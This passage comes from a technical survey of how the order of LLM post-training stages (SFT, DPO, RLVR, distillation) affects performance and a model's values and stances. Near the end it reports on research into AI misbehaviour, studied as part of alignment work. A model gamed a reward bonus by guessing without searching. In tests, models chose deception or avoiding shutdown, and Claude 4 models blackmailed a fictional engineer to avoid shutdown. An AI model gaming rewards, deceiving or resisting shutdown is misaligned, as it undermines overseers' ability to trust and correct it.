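The obvious remedy is to minimise the weighted sum of the SFT and DPO losses directly, but computing both losses at every step takes more memory and time. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that use less of both. In ALRIGHT, each step is a DPO update with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT update otherwise, so the average update is the same as for the weighted sum. In MAXRIGHT, each step trains on whichever loss has the larger weighted gap from its own best value. To save time, it compares the losses only once every few steps.

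In a simplified model where only the last layer is trained, ALRIGHT's distance from the best compromise provably shrinks at least as fast as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. The bound is a constant times this expression, which falls from 0.46 after 100 steps to 0.09 after 10,000.

They tested both orders on Pythia-1B, a small open model, using demonstrations written by GPT-4 and preference pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. The later stage had more influence on the final model. With DPO first, the model ended up close to the SFT optimum even when DPO had five times as many passes over the data. With SFT first, its DPO loss was better than with the alternating methods, but its SFT loss was usually worse. Minimising the weighted sum of the two losses directly gave a good balance but took over 50% longer than training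 in sequence, whereas the alternating methods added little time.

For the larger Llama 3 8B, they tested only SFT followed by DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each model's answers to those in the HH-RLHF test set. The columns show the split between SFT and DPO, either as passes over the data or as the matching value of $\lambda$.

| Training | 3 parts SFT, 1 part DPO | Equal parts | 1 part SFT, 3 parts DPO |
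|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Weighted sum | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

The differences are large. Forgetting the preference training can't explain them, because DPO was the last stage in the sequential runs. More likely, GPT-4's demonstrations were better than many of the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, and finishing with DPO moved the model away from its best examples. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since the joint runs could stop once they reached a target loss and the sequential runs could not. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, all four methods scored between 72% and 76%.

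### A low loss is not always the goal

Fernando and colleagues treat any rise in the first stage's loss as harm, which the toy model shows can be misleading. The model gives the chosen answer with probability $1/(1+e^{\theta/2})$ and the demonstrated answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta/2})$. These are 92% and 8% at the "best compromise", $\theta = -5$, and both are 50% at $\theta = 0$. Yet $\theta = -5$ scores better, because DPO measures change relative to a reference policy that already gives the chosen answer more than 99% of the time, so a fall to 50% counts as a large loss.

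When preference training follows SFT, SFT loss can rise even though the model has lost nothing useful. Preference training is meant to teach the model to give better answers than its demonstrator, and the loss rises when the model moves from an adequate demonstrated answer to a better one. A rising loss therefore doesn't prove harm, but it is a reason to test the model's behaviour, for instance whether it still follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests.

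### One loss for demonstrations and preferences

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, removes the boundary between the stages. It trains a base model on preference pairs with one loss and no reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of answer $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the preference term. The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens. The second term falls as the odds of the chosen answer rise relative to those of the rejected one.

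Suppose $p$ is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, so their odds are 1 and 2/3. If training lowers these probabilities to 0.25 and 0.18, the ratio of the odds stays about the same, and so does the second term, but the first term doubles from 0.69 to 1.39. ORPO therefore penalises likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen answer's probability that DPO allows. CPO, which did about as well without a separate SFT stage in an earlier experiment, works in a similar way.

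But such methods restrict the use of separate datasets for the two kinds of training, as Fernando and colleagues point out. In ORPO, the chosen answers also serve as the demonstrations. A developer with millions of good demonstrations and far fewer preference pairs would have to leave out most of the demonstrations or train on them separately.

### Mixed methods for reasoning

Since 2025, many researchers have tried to combine SFT with RLVR. The main aim is to let expert solutions help with problems that the model never solves by itself. Researchers call these methods "mixed-policy" because some of the training answers come from the model itself and others come from an expert. Five of them use the same 46,000 mathematics problems, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1:

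- LUFFY adds the expert's solutions to the group of answers that GRPO compares.
- ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT on problems that the model fails to solve.
- SRFT applies both losses to every batch and adjusts their weights according to the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its next-token choices are.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the opening of an expert solution and lets it write the rest.
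- HPT uses SFT when all the model's attempts at a problem fail and GRPO otherwise.

The papers that proposed these methods reported better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that several of these comparisons used faulty SFT runs.

The more serious fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used software library for training large models. To save memory, developers split a batch into smaller pieces, add up the gradients, and update the model. When DeepSpeed kept the optimizer in the computer's main memory instead of on the graphics processors, only the first piece's gradients reached the optimizer, so the model learned from a fraction of each batch, with no error message. DeepSpeed's developers introduced the fault in September 2024 and have since accepted a correction from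 Limozin and colleagues.

The second fault was in the training framework OpenRLHF, which computed the average loss within each piece of a batch and then averaged the results as if every piece had the same number of tokens. If one piece has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, each token in the first has nine times as much influence as a token in the second, although all should count equally.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT alone, correcting the faults separately and then together. Its average on six benchmarks was 48.3 with both faults, 49.1 with only the averaging fixed, 53.4 with only the optimizer fixed, and 54.0 with both fixed. Training in a separate framework, verl, gave almost the same average, 53.8. The mixed methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer fault had lowered only the baseline. SRFT's baseline had a different weakness, a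 learning rate ten times lower than in the other studies. Switching to the other studies' settings, including the higher learning rate, raised its average from 48.3 to 53.8.

The next table compares the corrected pipeline with the mixed methods. The second column covers science and general-knowledge tests that none of the models had trained on.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
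|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

On mathematics, SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat the best mixed method by almost 4 points with Qwen and by 22 with Llama. SRFT, a mixed method, still led on the other subjects, mostly because of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 46.4% and the sequential model scored 40.6%. SFT alone scored 24.6% on these questions, about what guessing would give on a four-option test, and reinforcement learning then recovered much of the loss. Mixing may therefore protect knowledge outside the training subject better than a heavy SFT stage does.

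Training rewards help explain why Llama benefited so much from the sequence. After SFT, it solved about 60% of the training problems at the start of reinforcement learning and then kept improving. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Much of the computation in such a mixed run therefore goes into attempts that earn no reward. Running SFT first makes correct solutions common, and it uses much less computation per example because it doesn't sample answers. With only 50 reinforcement steps at a higher learning rate, the Qwen pipeline still averaged 55.6 on mathematics, using about 55% of LUFFY's computation.

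The rebuttal has limits. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each and took the other methods' scores from the original papers, which used a different prompt template for Llama. They tested two models, both trained only on mathematics. They also note that nobody has tried these mixed methods on a model that has already had a sound SFT stage, where mixing might still help.

### A newer method that selects useful demonstrations

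Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, argue that the problem is indiscriminate mixing. In their experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base, adding the SFT and reinforcement objectives together gave an average of 40.1 on five mathematics benchmarks, below the 42.9 of reinforcement learning alone. Their method, BRIDGE, tries to use demonstrations only where they increase the reward. It trains three sets of weights:

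1. The main model $\theta$ learns from a weighted mixture of SFT and reinforcement learning.
2. A comparison copy $\hat\theta$ learns from reinforcement learning alone.
3. A small set of added weights $w$ learns to make the main model earn more reward than the comparison copy, while still fitting the demonstrations.

The objective for the added weights is

$$J(w) = (1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta,w) + \lambda\,\big[J_{\text{RL}}(\theta,w) - J_{\text{RL}}(\hat\theta,w)\big]$$

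The bracketed term measures how much the demonstrations have helped. BRIDGE averaged 49.9 and took 33.5 hours, while SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 45.5 and took 39.1 hours. Without the third step, BRIDGE's average fell to 40.3.

Much of the 4.4-point lead comes from one small test. On AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, BRIDGE scored 70.0% and the sequential model 52.5%, a difference of seven problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the sequential model scored slightly higher, 80.4% to 79.0%. The training ran in verl, so the fault in DeepSpeed probably doesn't explain BRIDGE's lead, but the SFT baseline may have been weak for other reasons. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SFT lowered the average score from 20.7 to 18.3 before reinforcement learning began. BRIDGE's results are evidence that selective mixing can work, but they don't yet show that it beats well-tuned SFT followed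 by reinforcement learning.

### On-policy distillation as the first stage

On-policy distillation offers another way to combine imitation with practice. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model scores every token of it. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. It minimises the average, over the student's own answers, of

$$D(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

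Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer $y$, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the token at position $t$. As in DAgger, the student gets feedback on situations it reaches itself. SFT also gives feedback on every token, but on text the model didn't write. RLVR uses the model's own text but gives only one reward for the whole answer.

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, tested whether distillation prepares a model for RLVR better than SFT does. They trained one set of Qwen3-4B-Base models through SFT on correct solutions from a teacher, Qwen3-14B, and another set through on-policy distillation from the same teacher. Both sets then had the same 260 steps of GRPO.

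The distilled and SFT models began reinforcement learning with similar accuracy on seven mathematics and science benchmarks, with the SFT models slightly ahead on average. At the end, the distilled models scored between 38.5% and 43.1% and the SFT models between 33.4% and 36.8%. The SFT models had stopped improving by about step 100, while the distilled models were still improving when training ended. Differences in entropy don't explain the gap, because some SFT models began with higher entropy than distilled ones and still had lower final scores. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that distillation helps because it trains the student on the kind of text that reinforcement learning will later sample.

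The best result came from the checkpoint after 50 steps of distillation, when accuracy peaked. Later checkpoints matched the teacher more closely but were less accurate, and reinforcement learning didn't fully make up the difference.

SFT can still help. A short SFT stage before distillation raised the student's best score from 33.6% to 35.4% and prevented the later decline, with little further benefit after 75 to 150 steps. The findings come from small models and subjects with checkable answers, and the method needs a teacher that can score the student's tokens.

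### Imitation after reinforcement

Acikgoz and colleagues also reversed the order. They first trained the student with RLVR, which raised its accuracy to 38.5%, then distilled it from the same 14B teacher. Distillation erased the gain, even though the teacher was slightly more accurate, at about 42%. The student fell to 28.4%, close to the 29.2% reached by a student without any reinforcement learning.

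Using reinforcement learning on the teacher instead gave a very different result. RLVR raised the teacher's accuracy from 42% to about 57%, and students distilled from it peaked at up to 43.7%. A short SFT stage followed by distillation from the improved teacher gave a final score of 43.8%, compared with 29.2% for distillation alone, though the extra stages took more computation.

Imitation after reinforcement learning therefore seems to work best when the examples reflect what the model gained from it. DeepSeek-R1's second SFT round fits this pattern, since most of its demonstrations were correct answers from the model that had just finished reinforcement learning. Demonstrations from an older or weaker source are more likely to undo those gains.

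### How developers order the later stages

Many current pipelines have several reinforcement stages, so developers also have to decide which reward comes first. Two pipelines that have been described in detail both start with SFT and end by rewarding the model using a learned measure of what people like. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model, and *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model from the company Zyphra.

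| Stage | Rufus-Air | ZAYA1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT | SFT |
| 2 | Mathematics, science and puzzles | Mathematics and puzzles |
| 3 | Programming | 400 puzzle-like environments of adjustable difficulty |
| 4 | Instruction following | Mathematics and programming |
| 5 | Using tools, then coding and search agents | Chat, style and instruction following |
| 6 | RLHF with a reward model | – |

Chang and colleagues order the stages partly from basic to advanced skills and partly by how easily a model could exploit each stage's reward. A program that runs code against tests, for example, is harder to exploit than a reward model. They put the most exploitable reward last so that the model spends less time training on it.

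Their own training runs showed this danger. In the search stage, they gave a small bonus for putting the final answer in a box, and the model learned to get the bonus by guessing without searching. In the instruction stage, they tried rewarding optional qualities as well as required ones, and the answers became long and repetitive. They still put instruction following early, even though a language model judges some of the answers, because the model being trained was already close to the desired behaviour and had little room to exploit the judge.

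The final RLHF stage was short, and the released model is the checkpoint from iteration 29. During this stage, the model's win rate on a set of difficult chat prompts rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, while the other benchmarks the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points.

ZAYA1-8B was trained on a similar principle. Washbourne and colleagues wanted to get as much as possible from checkable rewards before introducing preferences, so they ran 1,480 steps on mathematics, puzzles and code and then 384 on behaviour. They put instruction following in the last stage, whereas Rufus-Air has it before the agent stages. The main comparison of ZAYA1-8B with larger models uses the checkpoint from before the behavioural stage, so it can't show whether that stage reduced mathematical ability.

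Neither account shows that its order is the best one. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they base some conclusions on experience rather than full comparisons, but they do report one direct test, in which instruction training brought larger gains after the reasoning stage than straight after SFT. They also warn that later stages can still undo earlier gains, because every stage changes the same weights. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 65.6% to 67.8% in the coding-agent stage but fell back to 65.6% in the released model.

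Olmo 3 instead puts its preference stage before RLVR. This doesn't directly contradict Rufus-Air's rule, because DPO learns from fixed pairs and gives the model no reward model to exploit. But later training can undo the gains from the preference stage, and Olmo 3's chat score fell back to its SFT level during the longer RLVR run.

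## Which stage sets a model's values, and can a later one change them?

In most experiments on this question, SFT largely sets the positions a model takes on contested issues, and ordinary preference training changes them less. This is in large part because the two answers in a preference pair seldom express different values. When researchers build pairs that do, preference training can reverse a model's position. A second round of SFT can also reverse it.

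Researchers in these studies measure "values" narrowly, by recording whether a model's answers support or oppose a policy, which survey option it picks, or which action it chooses in a dilemma. These measures don't show why the model gives those answers. A model that usually speaks in favour of immigration may only be reproducing the most common attitude in its training data, and it may behave differently when it has tools and a task to finish.

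### Two supervised datasets, two sets of stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models' stances through both stages of training. They started with prompts that people from 75 countries had written, removed the purely factual ones, and kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular points in training, the model answered each of the 550 questions five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer $y$ was to express each stance $s$ (support, neutral or oppose) on the topic $T$. The model's value on a topic is the average of these estimates:

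$$v_\theta(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{X}_T,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,p(s\mid x,y,T)\,\big]$$

$\mathcal{X}_T$ is the set of questions on that topic. A shift is the value at the end of a stage minus the value at its start, so a shift of 0.38 means an increase of 38 percentage points.

The team ran SFT on four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using two popular datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains about 52,000 instructions and answers generated by another OpenAI model. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 0.38, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca changed the neutral share by only 0.01 but raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 0.15.

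These shifts match the training data. Of the examples on the 11 topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals or near-refusals, which GPT-3.5 tended to produce. The datasets were meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but models also learned from them how to respond to questions about immigration.

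### Why ordinary preference data changed less

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the supervised models with PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is similar to DPO but has no reference policy. It compares the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected answers and trains the model until the chosen answer leads by a set margin. The table shows the shifts after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
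|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That description fits the results on abortion better than those on climate action, where SimPO raised support by 0.27, a larger shift than Alpaca had caused on immigration. SFT produced the largest shift, but preference training on standard data still changed at least one stance.

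Their explanation is a low "value gap" between the chosen and rejected answers. They estimated the stance of both answers in each pair from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and in most pairs the two stances were nearly the same. For instance, two answers about immigration might both be neutral, but one is longer and more polite. Training on such a pair teaches the model about length and politeness, but almost nothing about which stance to take on immigration.

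The training settings may also have contributed. The learning rate for SFT was 40 times the rate for PPO and SimPO, and WildChat supplied about four times as many examples as either preference dataset. These settings are common, so the result fairly reflects common practice, but it doesn't show that SFT is inherently better at changing values.

### Preference pairs that disagree about values

To test the explanation, the team built a dataset with a large value gap. A Qwen model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset marked the supporting answer as chosen, and the other marked the opposing answer. The next table shows how much the chosen stance rose in the Llama 3B model previously trained on WildChat.

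| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
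| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

With suitable preference pairs, DPO changed stances more than SFT had. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the supervised model already favours and only partly shifts the model towards one it doesn't. This fits the immigration results but not the abortion results, where a rise of 0.90 means that the model ended up opposing abortion in at least 90% of its answers, whatever its earlier position.

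The paper attributes PPO's small effect to the KL penalty and reports larger shifts when the penalty was weakened. For SimPO, it notes that the training signal fades once the chosen answer leads by the required margin. Both explanations are plausible, but DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two methods, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of larger updates.

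The size of PPO's effect also depended on the starting model. In models trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54 and to climate action by 0.42. The published shifts for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models are identical, so at least one set is probably a misprint. The WildChat model may have shifted less because its answers were mostly neutral, which gave PPO few opposing answers to reinforce.

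Developers can create a value gap from existing preference data, without synthetic answers. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched datasets including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF for pairs in which one answer clearly fitted a particular value better. They took the values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. They first ran SFT on about 20,000 examples, after removing anything relevant to those values, then ran DPO on 4,000 selected pairs for a single value. They repeated this for 49 values and four base models, and the training consistently moved models towards the chosen value. The datasets that had little effect when used whole in the earlier study therefore contain pairs that can teach values.

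Liu, Bhatia and colleagues used 11,188 dilemmas that set two values against each other, and found that training on one value also changed the model's choices on others. Similarity between two values' descriptions hardly predicted these side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the values predicted them better, with one of up to 0.45. A developer therefore can't tell from a list of value names which ones will change together.

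### How training exaggerates an imbalance of opinion

Real training data usually contains a mixture of views. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues controlled the mixture using multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared two groups at a time, divided by party, education or religion, and kept only the questions on which the groups' most common answers differed. For each comparison they built 11 training sets, with the share of answers from one group rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

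They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters along five paths:

- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

The agreement score measures which group a model resembles. If a model trained on a share $p$ of the first group's answers matches that group's majority on $n_1$ questions and the other group's on $n_2$, its score is

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

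The amplification score measures how far the model exaggerates the imbalance in its data. It is $\mathrm{Agr}(p)-p$ when $p$ is above 0.5 and $p-\mathrm{Agr}(p)$ when $p$ is below 0.5. Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model gives the Democratic answer to 85 questions, the Republican answer to 10 and neither to 5. Its agreement score, $\mathrm{Agr}(0.7)$, is 85/95, or 0.89, and its amplification score is $0.89-0.70=0.19$.

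On questions covered by the training data, all five paths amplified the imbalance. Amplification remained when Liu, Xu and colleagues counted each model's full distribution over the options, so it is not fully explained by counting only the most likely answer, which can turn a 70–30 split into 100–0. It largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although they still leaned towards the group with more answers in the data. On questions that the training data did not cover, the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and the leaning stopped growing once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

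Amplification was weakest when GRPO came last, after DPO, and much stronger when the order was reversed. In this comparison, every stage used a balanced mixture except the last, which used the unbalanced one. The researchers suggest that DPO makes a model very confident in its answers, so the samples that GRPO compares are nearly all the same and earn the same reward. If so, amplification was low because GRPO taught the model little from the unbalanced data, and GRPO after DPO would also be a poor way to remove a leaning that the model already had.

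### Removing an existing leaning

The next experiment confirmed this. Liu, Xu and colleagues used SFT to create 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then varied the mixture in the final stage of each path to find which one would bring the score back to 0.5.

A second SFT stage worked for all 11 versions, with 40% to 60% of the new answers coming from Democrats. The earlier leaning made little difference, as the theory of imitation would suggest.

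DPO kept more of the earlier leaning. With a balanced mixture, models stayed close to where they had started. The strongly partisan versions needed a clear majority of answers from the other party. After GRPO, some versions could not reach 0.5 with any mixture, probably because a model that almost always gives one party's answer rarely samples the other's. Paths that included both DPO and GRPO removed the least of a leaning, and the path from SFT to DPO to GRPO kept the most. However, the first two stages of those longer paths both used the original mixture, so the models had more training toward the leaning before the last stage began.

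Supervised training gave the most predictable control, but it was also among the methods that most exaggerated imbalances in the training data. A developer who uses it to correct a model's leaning therefore needs a carefully balanced dataset.

Every path in this study began with SFT, because the base models had to learn to reply with an option number before anyone could score or reward their answers. So the study can compare what follows SFT, but it can't show how values would develop without SFT.

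### Models with the same answers can differ in stability

Two models that give the same answers may respond differently to pressure. To test this, Liu, Xu and colleagues took the questions on which a model gave the answer of the party it leaned towards, and measured the flip rate, the share on which an intervention made it switch to the other party's answer. The interventions were prompting the model to ignore its earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer, shrinking the last stage's weight changes, and fine-tuning the model further on the other party's answers. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after two stages of training. The first column gives the model's leaning after each stage.

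| Leaning after each stage | Override prompt | Last update reduced | Further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, neutral | 58% | 7% | 27% |
| Republican, Republican | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Democratic, Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican, neutral | 7% | 1% | 28% |
| Democratic, neutral | 5% | 21% | 39% |
| Republican, Democratic | 2% | 59% | 37% |
| Democratic, Republican | 6% | 48% | 35% |

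Prompts easily swayed models that had been neutral throughout, but rarely swayed models that had started with a leaning and then become neutral, even though the two groups' final scores were in the same range. When the second stage had reversed the first, the new position also held up well against prompts, but partly undoing the last update brought back the old answers to about half the questions. The first stage can therefore still matter after a later one has reversed the model's answers. This evidence comes from one model and one political division, and it covers survey answers rather than behaviour under pressure in real use.

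### Harmlessness first or helpfulness first?

Preference training often has several objectives, and a later one can weaken an earlier one, much as SFT undoes part of DPO in the theorem of Fernando and colleagues. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) tested two DPO stages in both orders on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. It measured the reward margin, the quantity inside the logistic function in DPO's loss. The reference policy for these measurements was always the original assistant, so zero means no average change from it. The table shows results for the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF.

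| Order | Objective | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, then helpful | Harmless | 0.925 | 0.707 |
| Harmless, then helpful | Helpful | −0.508 | 0.283 |
| Helpful, then harmless | Helpful | 0.731 | 0.228 |
| Helpful, then harmless | Harmless | −0.362 | 0.609 |

In both orders, the second stage weakened the effect of the first but did not erase it. When trained first, harmlessness lost about a quarter of its margin and helpfulness lost more than two thirds. Training for harmlessness first also left the model with slightly higher final margins on both objectives, which is a small point in favour of that order on this dataset.

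On another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmless margin instead rose, from 14.1 after training for harmlessness to 16.9 after further training for helpfulness. The harmless answers in that dataset give a much stronger signal, and its two objectives seem to support each other. A single order of objectives is therefore unlikely to suit every dataset.

Direct conflict between the objectives doesn't seem to explain the losses on HH-RLHF. Bhandari and colleagues compared the directions in which the two objectives would change the trained weights and found them nearly at right angles, whereas opposing objectives would point in opposite directions. They suggest that indirect drift causes the losses. However, they only scored fixed pairs of answers and didn't examine what the model wrote. A margin can rise while both answers become less likely, so a better harmless margin doesn't guarantee fewer harmful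 replies.

### What models learn before the supervised stage

The studies of stances and survey answers compare stages of assistant training and largely omit pretraining. However, base models already distinguish between moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven base models for the five categories of moral foundations theory, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. All seven had internal directions that separated text about each category, and assistant training rearranged these directions rather than creating them. The test for separation was lenient, though, and a model can distinguish cruelty from unfairness without objecting to either.

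Sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user without new evidence, shows how a general habit and its details can come from different training stages. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story and a verdict they had written for it, then measured how much more often it dropped the verdict after a user disagreed than after a neutral remark.

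In most model lines, the habit of giving way was present before assistant training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the extra chance of giving way rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps late in pretraining, when its developers added text containing instructions. In Apertus 8B, it rose only during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), from 0.10 to 0.27. Across the lines, assistant training then raised or lowered this extra chance by a median of 0.11.

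Assistant training mostly determined which stories a released model gave way on. To measure this, Huang and Cai predicted each final model's pattern from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for verdicts the model would drop anyway. For the two main versions of the Olmo model, the SFT checkpoint removed 53% and 89% of the remaining prediction error, and the DPO checkpoint removed over 90% for both. Pretraining checkpoints removed at most 15%.

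Five other versions of the same model went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For them, the base model alone removed between 33% and 94% of the error. There is little evidence about how skipping SFT affects a model's values, but these results suggest that models trained this way stay closer to their base. The versions also trained on different data, so the missing SFT stage may not be the only cause.

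A controlled experiment on pretraining text provides stronger evidence. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI in their training data. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic articles and stories in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. The models then chose between two actions in scenarios involving, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the synthetic text.

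All versions then went through the same SFT and DPO, which did not remove the difference. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model. Safety examples were only a small part of the supervised and preference data, and they focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than on deception or the pursuit of power, so the experiment did not test how much targeted later training could change the models' behavior. Many of the synthetic documents also described situations like those in the test, although the base model also improved on questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

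Differences from early training do not always persist. In one experiment, a model trained on text about badly behaved AI was more misaligned than the ordinary model before assistant training but less misaligned afterwards. The researchers suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

### When laboratories teach values

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published evidence from their own models that much of alignment is in place before reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the usual Gemini SFT, then compared them with the released models on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task with an opportunity to cheat. The scores were very similar, which the team had not expected. The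 team concluded that SFT is an effective stage at which to work on Gemini's safety, but warned that the result may not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini.

The experiment doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, since both sets of models had the same pretraining. Nor does it show that reinforcement learning is unimportant for values. Another model often writes the SFT answers, and SFT may pass on habits that this teacher model acquired through reinforcement learning.

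Anthropic has moved part of its teaching ahead of the chat stage. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes its response to a test in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers traced the failure mainly to a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of chat. When the model acted as an agent with tools, it therefore fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do in such a story.

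SFT on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant declined similar temptations lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%, a smaller drop than the team expected. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as a set 28 times its size that closely resembled the test, and did better on a broader assessment of alignment.

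The team then trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well, before running SFT on chat. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. To see whether such gains last, Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on the documents, and applied the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness to all four. The document-trained versions kept their advantage to the end of the run.

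The reinforcement learning in that comparison rewarded harmless behaviour, so it didn't push the model to unlearn the earlier lessons. Kutasov and colleagues say they wouldn't expect their documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating. They still rely on reinforcement learning, and found that more varied safety environments improved the results.

It is less clear how widely the effect of such documents extends. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested documents added late in pretraining. They improved behaviour in chat, especially early in reinforcement learning, but did not generally improve results on tests of scheming by AI agents. In most settings, documents about misaligned AI helped as much as documents about aligned AI, so the documents may work mainly by making the relevant ideas more familiar to the model, and less by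 giving it good examples to follow.

### Habits that demonstrations pass on by accident

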